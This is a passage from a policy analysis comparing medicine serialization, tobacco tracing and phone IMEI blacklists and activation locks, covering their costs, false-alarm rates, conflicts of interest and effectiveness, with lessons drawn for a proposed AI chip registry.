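Counterfeit Ozempic has also repeatedly entered the legitimate American supply chain. FDA (2025) describes seizures of thousands of units in 2023, several hundred in April 2025 and dozens more late in 2025. The 2023 warning lists only one serial number, which suggests that counterfeiters printed the same number on many packs. The April 2025 fakes had a genuine lot number but false serial numbers, according to WBHM's *The FDA warns patients about counterfeit Ozempic that may be in circulation*. A company that compared only lot numbers would have missed them, but asking the maker about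 any one serial number should have exposed them. The most recent fakes also had a genuine lot number, and FDA told pharmacists to check where the expiry date was printed on the label. The maker, Novo Nordisk, reported those fakes in November 2025, after the deadlines for makers and wholesalers to exchange pack-level records.

American records should be more useful against theft. In 2009 thieves in North Carolina took a truck holding more than 120,000 vials of insulin. Wholesalers then sold the drug to pharmacies in Texas, Georgia and Kentucky, and diabetic patients reported health problems, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2014). If someone offered a wholesaler that insulin today, the wholesaler should ask for a record of the previous sale, which a thief wouldn't have. The European Commission's review describes a colon-cancer medicine that thieves stole from hospitals. Someone tampered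 with it, and wholesalers sold it under false credentials.

Paperwork is reliable only if the companies that fill it in are honest. Two brothers who owned Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland, bought more than 28,000 bottles of HIV medicine from black-market suppliers between April 2020 and September 2021. Many of the bottles came from patients who had sold their prescriptions. The Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced* says the brothers paid $92.8 million for the drugs and sold them to pharmacies with falsified paperwork. One patient took an antipsychotic drug from a bottle labeled as HIV medicine and lost consciousness for 24 hours. A court sentenced the brothers to 18 and 20 years in prison in 2026. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, a group that campaigns against counterfeit drugs, lists the case as under appeal.

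The European check would have been better at catching this fraud, because a pharmacist would already have marked many of the numbers as used. An American manufacturer asked about the same bottles could truthfully have confirmed that the numbers were genuine. But the law required only batch-level records at the time, so the case is not a test of the finished American system. Under pack-level rules, the brothers would have needed a plausible false history for every bottle.

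Neither system covers unlicensed sellers, where authorities find most fakes. An Interpol operation in March 2026 seized more than 6.4 million doses of unauthorized or fake medicines in about 90 countries, according to *Globaler Schlag gegen kriminelle Netzwerke im Arzneimittelhandel* (2026), a statement from Pharmig, the Austrian drug industry's association. Pharmig calls online trade a main route for such medicines, and no pharmacist scans the packs people buy from illegal websites.

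A pharmacist wants to know whether a pack is fake and has good reason to report a fake. But a Chinese company that buys restricted chips on the gray market usually knows what it is buying and will not look up the serial number in an American database.

### Eleven million alarms

The European system handles about 14 billion transactions a year and had an alert rate of 0.08 percent in December 2025, according to Queirós's presentation for EMVO, *EMVO and EMVS Update*. She does not say what the rate is a percentage of. Finland's verification body, Fimvo (2026), defines its rate as alerts per verification action, so the European rate is probably defined similarly. If it applies to every transaction, the system produces about 11.2 million alerts a year, or roughly 31,000 a day.

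Very few of these alerts can involve fakes. The Commission's 2024 review, citing EMA's records, reports only 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines since 2019. Even if all 11 had occurred in a single year, there would have been about a million alerts per case at the current rate. The comparison is rough because one case can involve many packs, and because EMA's count covers only medicines that the EU authorizes centrally, which leaves out cases that national regulators handle on their own. But unless the count misses an extraordinary number of cases, almost every alert is a false alarm, meaning a warning about a legitimate pack.

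This happens whenever people use a fairly accurate test to look for something very rare. Before the European system started, a common estimate was that 0.005 percent (one in 20,000) of packs in the legal supply chain were fake. If that was right and every scan of a fake raises an alert, the share of alerts that involve a fake is 0.005 percent divided by the alert rate.

| Alert rate | Alerts in 14 billion transactions | Alerts that involve a fake |
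|---|---|---|
| 3% (Europe, early phase) | 420 million | 1 in 600 |
| 0.08% (Europe, December 2025) | 11.2 million | 1 in 16 |
| 0.05% (EMVO's target) | 7 million | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01% (Finland, 2025) | 1.4 million | 1 in 2 |

An alert at a pharmacy today is therefore probably caused by a technical fault, even if the share of fakes is as high as the estimate, which is probably too high. If the true share is 100 times lower, only one alert in 1,600 involves a fake.

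The 3 percent figure comes from EMVO's early warnings, which RAPS's *40% of manufacturers fail to connect* reported. EMVO wanted at least a hundredfold reduction before countries began to enforce the rules fully. If both figures measure the same thing, the fall to 0.08 percent is about 38-fold, and most of it happened before 2023. Queirós reports a 56 percent drop between January 2023 and December 2025, which implies a rate of about 0.18 percent at the start of that period.

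False alarms occur mainly when makers upload wrong data, scanners misread codes, or pharmacists check out the same pack twice. If a maker ships a batch without uploading its numbers, every pack in the batch can raise an alert. Each company that learned to upload its data properly could therefore have prevented thousands of alarms at once. EMVO has also been tracing the causes of alerts, fixing software and scanner problems, and trying to get countries to handle alerts the same way. It has not published how much each change helped.

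Many countries let pharmacists dispense a pack even if it had raised an alert, as long as the packaging looked right. Six EU countries still allowed this in March 2024. In Austria, an alert did not necessarily stop a sale until the trial phase ended in February 2026, seven years after the system started. By then the country's error rate had fallen to 0.01 percent or less, according to *Safety features AMVS*, from the Austrian regulator BASG.

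False alarms also led some pharmacists to stop scanning. In September 2023, pharmacies and hospitals failed to check out 26 percent of the packs they dispensed. Some pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that alerts delayed their work and annoyed patients. Hospitals also skipped scans because they handle so many packs that scanning each one takes too long. By December 2025, the share of packs checked out had risen to 90 percent. *European Medicines Verification Organisation* (Mjaanes, 2025) reports 10 billion packs a year, so roughly a billion a year are still not checked out. The serial number on each of those packs stays active after the medicine is gone, and a fake with a copy of that number would pass a scan.

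False alarms would be less of a problem for AI chips, because diversion is much more common than falsified medicine. In the earlier example, smugglers diverted 500 of 10,000 chips. At a false-alarm rate of 0.08 percent, checking every chip once would flag about eight legitimate chips and up to 500 diverted ones. Daily checks would produce about 2,800 false alarms a year. Officials could reduce that number by waiting until a chip fails several days in a row, since a diverted chip should keep failing after a brief technical fault would have cleared.

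### What a pack costs to check

Estimates of the European system's cost differ mostly because they count different things. Mihai Rotaru of EFPIA, the trade body for companies that develop new drugs, defended the system when it started (Rotaru, in *European Medicines Verification System*). The trade magazine The Medicine Maker published a critical article in 2018 from the point of view of generics makers, which sell cheap copies of older drugs.

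| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost per pack |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2015 | The database alone | Up to 2.2 euro cents |
| Rotaru | The whole system | About 3 euro cents |
| The Medicine Maker, 2018 | Generics makers' packaging lines | 10 euro cents |

The Commission expected the whole system to cost between €205 million and €833 million a year. That is about 2 to 8 cents per pack across 10 billion packs, so Rotaru's figure is plausible but near the low end.

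The magazine's figure for generics assumes that upgrading a packaging line costs about €500,000, that a line lasts five years, and that generics makers have 10,000 lines. That comes to €1 billion a year, or 10 cents for each of 10 billion packs. The Commission forecast only €30 million to €210 million a year for the same companies, assuming that about 1,000 companies would each pay €30,000 to €210,000. At €100,000 per line per year, that would cover at most two lines per company, compared with ten in the magazine's estimate. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much equipment the companies had to upgrade. The magazine probably overstates the long-run cost, because it charges the full price of the upgrade again every five years. Even so, a few cents matter much more on a cheap generic than on a new cancer drug.

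American cost estimates are patchier. In FDAnews' *Manufacturers Estimate Price Tag for Track-and-Trace*, drug makers estimated that a medium-sized company would spend roughly $36 million to set up its system. Chien, de Jesus and colleagues tested a blockchain-based system at a busy hospital pharmacy and projected that it would cost 17 cents per unit, or more if regulators interpreted the law strictly. Nabiyeva and Wu's MIT thesis, *Serialization of Prescription Drugs in the US*, concluded that a central database would have cost proportionally more than the decentralized design that Congress chose.

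Cost estimates differ most for pharmacies. Before the 2013 law, American pharmacy groups estimated that tracking would cost each store $84,000 to $110,000 in the first year, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Track-and-trace mandate could be costly*. That could be as much as 2 percent of sales, when the average profit margin was 3 percent. The Commission forecast only €270 to €530 a year for a European community pharmacy. The American groups were lobbying against a mandate and gave a first-year cost, but the systems also differ. A European pharmacy mainly needs a scanner and an internet connection, while an American one has to receive and store records from all its suppliers. For small buyers of chips, looking up a number would likewise be much cheaper than keeping a full chain of custody.

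### Whether few fakes means success

Supporters of the European system point out that pharmacists find hardly any fakes. *Just how effective is FMD legislation*, an article in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Manufacturer, reported that British pharmacies had dispensed more than 45 million medicines in almost a year without any cases of falsification. It called this a clear indication that the measures had stopped the trade in fakes.

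But there may have been few fakes to stop. Every national regulator that answered the Commission's survey said its supply chain was safe before the new rules, and wholesalers and pharmacists agreed. If one pack in 20,000 had still been fake, those 45 million packs would have included about 2,250 fakes. Finding none could mean that the system scared off counterfeiters, that the old estimate was far too high, or that pharmacists missed the fakes. We can't tell from the British figure which explanation is right.

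Older records don't show whether falsification has fallen either. EMA knew of 30 potential cases from 2011 to 2016 and 11 confirmed cases from 2019 to 2024, but potential and confirmed cases aren't directly comparable. The Commission received 400 notifications of falsified medicines from 2013 to 2017, according to a Commission statement reposted by Chemycal. These counts depend heavily on who was counting and what they included. Neither EMA nor national regulators monitored falsification consistently before the new rules, so there is no reliable baseline.

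*The impact of global falsified medicines regulation on healthcare stakeholders*, a review by Melia, English and Naughton (2024), found only 13 suitable studies of rules against falsified medicines, 11 of them about the European directive. Most looked at how the rules affected pharmacies and hospitals, not at how many fakes they stopped. In one survey, 77.5 percent of respondents thought the system might improve patient safety. In another, a pharmacist called it a "huge amount of work for no real benefit". The review concluded that the rules do not yet clearly achieve their main aim.

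The Ozempic case is better evidence because the scans exposed fakes that had already fooled licensed wholesalers. The system probably deters some counterfeiters too, since a fake pack now needs a number that will pass the check. The Commission argues that the system keeps illegal products in illegal markets, which would protect people who use licensed pharmacies but not those who buy from unlicensed websites.

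Whether that protection is worth the money depends on how many fakes would otherwise get in. If one pack in 20,000 would be fake without the system, and the system stopped them all, a cost of 3 cents per pack would come to €600 per fake stopped. If fakes were 100 times rarer, it would come to €60,000. Rotaru argues that any number of fakes above zero is too many, but that reasoning would justify almost any expense. The Medicine Maker's article compares the system to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut, and warns that higher costs could push companies to withdraw cheap medicines, which would also harm patients.

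## Tracing tobacco and the question of who runs the system

Governments check medicines to protect patients, but they trace cigarettes mainly to collect tax. Cigarettes cost little to make and much of their price is tax, so a smuggler who avoids the tax can undercut legal shops and still make money. The EU and its member states lose about €13 billion a year to the illicit trade, according to an estimate quoted in the European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026), though the auditors say the figure should be treated with caution.

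There are three kinds of untaxed cigarettes. Some are genuine brands that leave the legal supply chain before anyone pays the tax. Others are "cheap whites", made legally in one country and usually sold in another without payment of duty. The rest are counterfeits from illegal factories. Tracing helps most with genuine brands, because their makers put a code on every pack and the firms that handle the packs record where they go.

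### One scan for thousands of packs

A machine prints a unique code on each pack. Scanning every pack at every stop would take far too long, so makers link the pack codes to codes on larger packages. When the factory wraps packs into a carton, it gives the carton its own code and records which packs are inside. It does the same when it puts cartons into a shipping case and cases onto a pallet.

Suppose a carton holds 10 packs, a case holds 50 cartons and a pallet holds 30 cases, for a total of 15,000 packs. When a wholesaler scans the pallet's code, the database records that all 15,000 packs linked to it have arrived. Over four transfers, that takes four scans instead of 60,000. If the wholesaler splits the pallet, staff have to scan each case or carton that leaves separately.

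The saving depends on the links being right. If someone swaps a carton after the factory has recorded it, the database lists those packs in the wrong place, and later scans of the pallet won't reveal the mistake. A chip registry could similarly link AI chips to the server that contains them, but an inspector who scanned only the server wouldn't notice if someone had removed chips from it.

In the EU, firms record each movement of tobacco packs up to their delivery to a shop. Unlike a pharmacist dispensing medicines, the shopkeeper does not record each pack as it leaves the system. The codes on the packs are meant to help after a seizure. An officer who finds untaxed packs in a van can look up the last firm that recorded having them and start the investigation there.

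### Why governments stopped trusting the makers

According to STOP (2019), a group that monitors the industry, all four of the big international cigarette companies have been complicit in smuggling: Philip Morris International, British American Tobacco (BAT), Japan Tobacco International and Imperial. A manufacturer gets paid when it sells to a distributor, whether or not anyone later pays the tax, and cheap untaxed packs can attract smokers who would otherwise buy less.

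Philip Morris patented its own system, Codentify, in the mid-2000s, after an out-of-court settlement with the EU. In 2010 it licensed Codentify to its main competitors for free. Machines in the factory generate the codes from secret keys, each of which allows a set number of codes. Anyone with the right keys can test whether a code is genuine, so no one has to store a list of every code. This is cheap and quick, but tax officials have to trust whoever holds the keys. The companies kept the details secret, so outsiders could not fully assess how secure the system was.

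Critics, including former industry employees and the secretariat of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, objected that companies that had profited from smuggling would be running the system meant to catch it. In 2016 Codentify passed to another company, Inexto. Tobacco Tactics, a research project at the University of Bath, records the reply that developers rebuilt the system "from scratch" after the transfer. Academic critics counter that Inexto kept its links with Philip Morris. A new owner removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a supplier that depends on cigarette companies for business still has reason to please them.

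The companies also had an interest in which systems governments bought. The campaign group STOP alleges that BAT used questionable payments in Kenya to block an independent system and promote Codentify, citing documents that appear to suggest this. STOP also reports that South Africa abruptly canceled a tender for a tracing system in 2020 amid strong industry opposition, and that Pakistan chose a company with ties to Codentify, then dropped that company after allegations of industry interference.

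### The rule against delegation

Countries responded to this history by adopting a treaty in 2012, the World Health Organization's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*. Under Article 8, which covers tracking and tracing, governments must not delegate any of their duties to the tobacco industry, and their tracing officials may deal with the industry "only to the extent strictly necessary", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*. But governments may make the industry pay. The treaty therefore separates funding a tracing system from running it, and the dispute over the European system is largely about whether the EU has done the same.

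The treaty also provides for a hub for exchanging information between national systems. An interim version has been running since September 2023, according to the Meeting of the Parties' *Global information-sharing focal point* (2024). GATC's *MOP4 at a glance* (2025), a briefing from an alliance of anti-tobacco groups, reports that at their 2024 meeting in Panama the parties agreed to prioritize tracing systems and warned one another about industry efforts to weaken the treaty.

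Representatives of 60 parties met again in Geneva in November 2025. They adopted a decision on sharing information about seizures and another on research into the key inputs for making cigarettes. Both address real gaps. A code on a seized pack is of limited use unless officials in the country where the pack left the legal chain learn of the seizure. When the EU's auditors looked at 10 seizures in each of four countries, they found cooperation with another member state in only 14 of the 40 cases.

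### Who does what in the European system

The EU began tracing cigarettes and rolling tobacco in 2019 and extended the system to all tobacco products in May 2024. Its rules divide the work between public authorities and companies that tobacco manufacturers pay.

| Task | Who does it | The maker's part |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing codes | A body that each member state appoints | Orders and pays for the codes |
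| Storing a maker's data | A company that the European Commission must approve | Proposes the company, signs the contract and pays |
| Holding a copy of all makers' data | A company that the Commission appoints | Bears the cost through fees |
| Auditing the first data store | An auditor that the Commission must approve | Proposes and pays the auditor |

Critics object most to the second and fourth rows. A storage company or auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason not to upset the maker. *Tobacco Taxes and Illicit Trade in the EU*, a paper from the Vienna economics institute wiiw, lists securing the system's independence from the industry among the measures needed to control illicit trade.

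The Commission maintains that EU law is in line with the protocol. It checks that code issuers, storage companies and their subcontractors are independent, and it can reject a maker's choice. The second copy of the data also makes it harder to alter records unnoticed, but it does not protect against false original entries, which would go into both copies. The EU could remove much of the conflict by collecting the same fees from makers and choosing the storage companies and auditors itself. That would add to the Commission's workload, and its *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) already calls the tracing system "very resource-intensive".

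Makers also have other channels of influence. BAT and Imperial signed agreements with the EU in 2010 that run until 2030 and cover tracing, intelligence sharing, and payments when officials seize the companies' genuine products. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, has never issued a notice of non-compliance under them, and nobody has assessed what the agreements achieve. About half of the member states also have voluntary agreements with makers. In the four countries the auditors visited, customs officials did not know what their country's agreements contained.

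The companies told the auditors that the 2010 agreement was outdated and that the money would do more good if it went directly to national authorities and frontline staff. Customs officials defended some cooperation with manufacturers, because their experts can examine seized machinery and tell whether cigarettes are genuine. That help is hard to replace, as Nvidia's help in identifying its chips would be. The auditors worry that without published terms, officials may gradually focus on the cases that matter most to the companies, such as counterfeits of their brands.

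### Rival estimates of the illicit trade

The best-known estimate comes from the consulting firm KPMG, which Philip Morris commissions to study 38 European markets. For 2025 it put illicit cigarettes at 41.8 billion, or 10.3 percent of EU consumption, the highest level in more than a decade, as EU Reporter (2026) reported. The illicit volume rose 7 percent from 2024 while total consumption fell 4 percent, according to Schröter (2026). Those figures imply that the illicit share rose from about 9.2 percent in 2024, but this increase overstates the growth in illicit volume because total consumption fell. The share would have risen to 9.6 percent even if the illicit volume had stayed the same.

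KPMG relies heavily on discarded packs. Field workers collect them from streets and bins, and analysts work out which country each pack was meant for and which packs are counterfeit. They then subtract an allowance for foreign packs that people bought lawfully while traveling. The size of that allowance strongly affects the estimate. For example, if 20 of every 100 packs collected in a city are foreign, an allowance of 10 packs gives an illicit share of 10 percent, while an allowance of 16 gives 4 percent.

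That is the main point in dispute in France. *Parallel tobacco markets* (2026), a critique published by the Finnish anti-smoking group Suomen ASH, cites much lower estimates for France than KPMG's. In those estimates, most of the untaxed consumption comes from cross-border shopping, much of it lawful. The critique also argues that the volumes have fallen substantially in recent years, whereas KPMG reports a rise across the EU. Anti-smoking groups have a stake in the answer as well, because the industry uses high estimates to argue against higher taxes and stricter rules.

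Independent researchers often start instead with surveys that ask people how much they smoke. They scale the answers up to the whole population and subtract taxed sales. Smokers tend to understate how much they smoke, which can make the illicit trade look too small. Researchers can also ask smokers to show their current pack, but people may hide an illegal one. Seizures are a poor substitute because they depend on how hard officials look. OLAF's operations led to the seizure of 427 million cigarettes worldwide, according to its 2025 report, which is about 1 percent of KPMG's estimate of illicit consumption in the EU that year.

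| Estimate | Who produced it | Illicit share |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2014–2023 | Euromonitor, a market research firm, as charted by wiiw | Roughly 8 to 11% |
| EU, 2023 | Commission, as quoted by the European Court of Auditors | 8.8% |
| EU, 2025 | KPMG, for Philip Morris | 10.3% |
| World, cited in 2025 | "Independent estimates" in a statement on the Geneva meeting, carried by Life Science World's *UN treaty talks conclude with calls for cooperation* (2025) | About 11% |

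wiiw advises caution with Euromonitor's data too, and recommends checking them against independent studies. A Commission study proposed ways to make an independent EU estimate in 2020, but the Commission still has not produced one. In the auditors' survey, only four member states had official data from which to estimate their illicit market. Others relied on industry-funded studies, so governments that keep makers at a distance from the tracing system still depend on them to find out whether it works.

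### What six years of codes have achieved

None of these estimates shows a clear fall in the EU's illicit share after 2019. Euromonitor's figures stayed within a few percentage points before and after tracing began, and KPMG's are now higher than before it began. The effect of tracing outside the EU is also hard to judge. Serbia has introduced a full tracing system, and Benin, Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire have strengthened theirs, according to WHO FCTC (2025), the treaty secretariat's progress report. But the secretariat has changed most of its indicators, so they can't be compared with those from earlier years.

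The trade has changed, so a flat or rising total does not prove that tracing failed. KPMG found that counterfeits are now the largest part of it, and the auditors report that officials have found illegal factories in almost every member state. One in Belgium ran four production lines around the clock, with machines that could each make about a million cigarettes an hour. Such factories typically last two to four months and earn back their set-up costs within weeks. Their operators have no reason to order codes from a government. EU law does not require anyone to trace the raw tobacco and machinery they use, although in July 2025 the Commission proposed closer monitoring of raw tobacco.

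Officials have also been seizing fewer genuine cigarettes relative to counterfeits. This is the best sign that the system works, because the share of genuine cigarettes should fall if tracing makes legal products harder to divert. But the evidence is weak, since illegal factories could have caused the same shift by making more counterfeits.

Official reviews have not settled whether the system works. The BMJ's *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations* (2025) criticised the lack of a report on the system's effectiveness after six years and almost 200 billion codes. The Commission's April 2026 evaluation credited the system with strengthening the legal supply chain, according to ITSA, a trade body for tax-stamp makers. ITSA disagrees and points to counterfeits that carry fake stamps and working QR codes, though its members would profit if governments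 bought more secure stamps. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of such evaluations, rated this one "negative", according to Table.Media's *Tobacco control* (2026). Tobacco Europe, which represents three of the largest makers, also attacked the evaluation's evidence, according to EU Reporter's *Tobacco Europe*. The auditors then found that nobody had comprehensively assessed whether the EU's measures against illicit tobacco work.

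The cost per pack is uncertain as well. The Commission estimates that member states together spend about €19.7 million a year on all their duties under EU tobacco law, including health warnings and advertising bans. KPMG's figures imply that Europeans legally smoke about 18 billion packs of cigarettes a year, so national governments spend at most about a tenth of a euro cent per pack on tracing. That figure leaves out the Commission's own costs and, more importantly, the industry's. Few companies gave the Commission cost figures, and it could not verify the ones it received. More than 40 percent of the businesses it consulted were concerned about the cost of the labeling, packaging and tracing rules.

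Even so, tracing would not have to stop much smuggling to be worth the money. If it cost one euro cent per pack in total, it would cost about €180 million a year, or 1.4 percent of the estimated €13 billion in lost tax. It would pay for itself if it replaced one illicit pack in 70 with a taxed one. A change that small would not show up in any of the current estimates.

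## Phone identity numbers, blacklists and activation locks

A mobile phone transmits an identity number to the network it joins, so an operator can recognize and block a stolen phone without finding it, whereas an officer needs a cigarette pack in hand to read its code. British operators block stolen phones fairly well, yet police in London recorded more than 81,000 phone thefts and robberies in 2024. Most of the stolen phones went abroad, often to countries where few networks use the shared list of stolen phones. Apple and Google can also lock a phone through their own servers, wherever it is, and since 2023 the London police have pressed them to make more use of that power.

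### The number and its check digit

The number, called the IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity), has 15 digits. GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, has allocated the codes for phone models since 2000, and manufacturers must register with one of its regional bodies to get them. GSMA's *TAC Allocation Training Modules 1 Programming Rules* (2024) uses the sample number 869161029912920, which breaks down like this:

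| Digits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 86 | The regional body that issued the model code |
| 916102 | The brand owner and model |
| 991292 | The individual phone |
| 0 | Check digit |

The first eight digits form the model code. The six serial digits allow at most a million phones per code, so a popular model needs several codes.

Anyone can work out the check digit from the other 14 digits. The first step is to double every second digit, starting with the second, and add together the digits of any two-digit result (6 becomes 12, then 3).

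| | | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| After doubling | 8 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

The second row adds up to 70. The check digit brings the total to a multiple of ten, so here it is 0. If a customer misread the last serial digit as 3, the total would be 72 and the check digit would have to be 8, so the operator's computer would reject the number.

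The check digit's only purpose is to catch such slips. According to *Composition of IMEI*, a document from the mobile phone standards body 3GPP, it protects against errors when customers report stolen phones, and phones do not transmit it when a network checks their number. The digit does not protect against forgery. That protection depends on manufacturers, who assign the serial digits and must neither use a number twice nor make it easy to change. AI chips could instead carry a secret cryptographic key, which is much harder to copy than a number.

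### From a theft report to a refusal of service

The owner reports the theft to the operator or the police. London's Metropolitan Police pass on the IMEI of every phone reported to them, if the owner knows it. The operator puts the number on a blacklist, which GSMA shares with other participating operators. When someone tries to use the phone, a participating network finds the number on the list and refuses service.

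The biggest gap is in participation by network operators. At a parliamentary hearing on phone theft, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the Metropolitan Police's technology chief, Darren Scates, said that GSMA's system covers about 10 percent of the world's operators. Coverage is poor in most of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. Because his figure counts operators rather than customers, the share of phone users on participating networks could be quite different.

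Blocking can also be incomplete because many phones contain more than one modem, each with its own IMEI. Scates would say only that British networks reliably block at least one of them. A phone with an altered IMEI does not match the blacklist, and if the new number belongs to somebody else's phone, an operator that blocks it may cut off an innocent customer. A blacklist does not affect a thief who breaks a phone up for its screen and circuit boards, because the phone no longer has to connect to a network.

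Police on the street often can't read the IMEI of a locked phone, so they can't link the phone to a victim even when they have caught the suspected thief. They have asked manufacturers to let locked phones display their IMEI.

### How a foreign market weakens a domestic block

Around mid-2024, the police gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of roughly 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. Scates estimated from the answers that 75 percent of phones stolen in London go abroad, with about 28 percent going to Algeria and another 28 percent to mainland China or Hong Kong. The BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs* later gave a police estimate that 78 percent of stolen phones had connected to overseas networks.

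Blocking a stolen phone in Britain removes its British buyers but hardly hurts a thief who can sell to an exporter. Suppose a local buyer would pay £350 for a working phone and an exporter would pay £330. A perfect block then costs the thief £20. Actual street prices are £300 to £400 for phones that cost £1,000 or more new. The Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft* reports that some stolen phones resell overseas within days for more than they cost new in Britain.

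According to the Metropolitan Police's *Three plead guilty following major Met mobile phone theft investigation*, a single network sent up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in 2024 and 2025, about 40 percent of all those stolen in London "during that period". However, 40,000 is only 26 percent of the roughly 153,000 phone thefts and robberies recorded in London over the two full years. The police percentage makes sense if the network operated for about 16 months. Either way, one group handled a large part of the trade, much as two companies account for most of the alleged chip smuggling.

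A country that receives stolen phones could close its market to them by registering the phones it allows. Unlike a blacklist, a register blocks any phone whose number isn't on it. Pakistan requires owners of imported phones to register them or lose service, which also helps it collect import tax. India has a central database that lets owners get a lost phone blocked nationwide, and Colombia has kept lists of both registered and stolen phones. A register catches invented numbers but not those copied from registered phones, just as a check on a medicine pack can miss a copied serial number. Registration also burdens every honest owner, whereas a blacklist requires action only from people who have lost a phone.

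Dion Price, who runs the phone-locking company Trustonic, urged the committee to set up a British register. The government would record every phone's IMEI on import, and manufacturers' existing locks could then disable any phone reported stolen. Price said customs officials already receive the numbers. Trustonic locks phones commercially in 35 countries, mainly for operators and shops that sell phones on credit. One Mexican customer had been losing 35 percent of the phones it financed to theft, fraud and unpaid debts, and Price said his system cut this to under 1 percent in 18 months. That figure includes customers who stopped paying, so it is weak evidence about street theft. Members of Parliament (MPs) asked what a national system would cost, but Price gave no figure. The system would not cover phones already in use.

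### How an activation lock works

Apple introduced Activation Lock in 2013 in response to an earlier wave of thefts. It turns on when an owner enables Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices, and it ties the phone to the owner's Apple account. If a thief erases the phone, it must contact Apple's servers before anyone can set it up again. The servers have a record of the account, and the phone requires the owner's password. Google's version, factory reset protection, works similarly through the previous owner's Google account and is on by default.

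Apple's activation lock reaches further than a network blacklist because an iPhone has to contact Apple's servers wherever it is. The lock works in Algeria, for example, without the cooperation of any network operator there. AI chips do not normally need to contact their maker before they start working, so Nvidia cannot block chips it has sold in this way, and many people would object to giving it that ability.

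Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) to the committee says that more than 90 percent of British users have Find My enabled, which makes the number of stolen iPhones in use abroad surprising. About 80 of every 100 phones reported stolen in London are iPhones. Apple said at the hearing that 91 percent of iPhones have the activation lock, and at that rate about 7 of the 80 do not. Even if none of the 20 other phones had a lock, only 27 of the 100 would be without one. Yet 78 connected to networks abroad, so at least 51 of those had a lock, unless thieves are good at picking phones without one. Some may have connected without becoming usable, since a locked phone can still contact the maker's servers. But the prices exporters pay suggest criminals often get past the lock.

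Thieves mostly do this by getting the owner's password. They watch people enter their passcodes in bars, send fake messages that appear to come from Apple, or threaten their victims. Google's Simon Wingrove also acknowledged that software has flaws. In 2024 Apple added Stolen Device Protection, which requires anyone changing the account password away from a familiar place to wait an hour and pass two face or fingerprint scans. About 55 percent of eligible British devices had it by mid-2025. Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026) reports that Apple strengthened the feature in 2026 with iOS 26.4, making it harder to reset a stolen iPhone or set it up as new.

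A locked phone can still be sold for parts, which Apple says can together be worth more than the phone. Apple extended its activation lock to parts in October 2024, but a part from a locked phone still works in another iPhone of the same model, with some features impaired. Price estimated that only 7 to 9 percent of stolen phones worldwide end up as parts. The Independent reported that MPs also doubted the companies' claim that most stolen phones go for parts, because so many had reconnected abroad.

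### What happened to theft

Price's American evidence comes from California, which required manufacturers to turn on a lock by default. He told the committee that theft fell by about half, but that the effect then faded because no central body kept the system up to date. He gave no crime figures, and he had a commercial reason to blame the lack of central control. He also dated the mandate to around 2018, but it took effect for new phones in July 2015. Apple had introduced its lock two years before that, so it would be hard to attribute even a fall by half to the law alone.

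The figures for London are better. The first row comes from Scates, and the others from the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026).

| Period | Phone thefts and robberies in London |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 64,000 |
| 2024 | 81,439 |
| 2025 | 71,867 |
| January–August 2025 | 49,136 |
| January–August 2026 | 39,793 |

Theft rose in 2024, more than a decade after Apple introduced its lock, so a lock that most people use does not keep theft down indefinitely. The "four-year low" in the police headline refers to August 2026, which had fewer offenses than the previous three Augusts but 20 percent more than August 2022.

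Theft then fell by 12 percent in 2025, before Apple's latest change. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* announced that change in June 2026, together with an agreement to share data on stolen phones. It reported that offenses in January to May were 20.6 percent lower than a year earlier. Subtracting those months from the totals for January to August gives a fall of about 16 percent for June to August, so the decline did not speed up after the announcement. This is only a rough test of the change, because Apple had released the update before the announcement and criminals may take time to react. Price has found that thieves need six to nine months to learn that they can't sell a locked phone.

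Policing probably explains more of the fall so far. Officers concentrated on Westminster, where offenses dropped by 45.8 percent in the first five months of 2026, or about 4,500 phones, which was two-thirds of the citywide reduction. In the rest of London, offenses fell by only about 10 percent. A worldwide lock should deter theft in every borough, although it might matter most in Westminster if professional gangs do more of the stealing there. Londoners may also have become more careful about taking out their phones in the street.

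The share of stolen phones that are reactivated would be more direct evidence. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reports that reactivations fell by around 60 percent. In their announcement, the police said only that a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated, and some of those may still have been on their way to a buyer. By October the police were reporting that criminals increasingly posed as trusted organizations to trick victims into giving up passwords. This suggests that the locks had made the criminals' work harder and that they had found a way to respond.

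### Whether makers should block stolen phones worldwide

In October 2023 the police asked Apple and Google to refuse their online services to any phone whose IMEI was on the stolen list. This block would still apply if a thief used the owner's password to turn off the activation lock, because the password does not remove the IMEI from the list.

Apple's main objection was that people would abuse such a block. Gary Davis, who handles regulatory matters there, told the committee that more than 1,000 people a month try to impersonate Apple's users to get their data or delete their accounts, sometimes for blackmail. An impostor could likewise report someone else's phone as stolen. Scates replied that Vodafone had seen no significant abuse of the British network block, and that companies can always undo a mistake. Vodafone's experience is reassuring but may not fully apply to a worldwide block,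 which would give a blackmailer much more leverage. Accepting requests only from the police would reduce the risk, and Davis said Apple was not opposed to discussing that.

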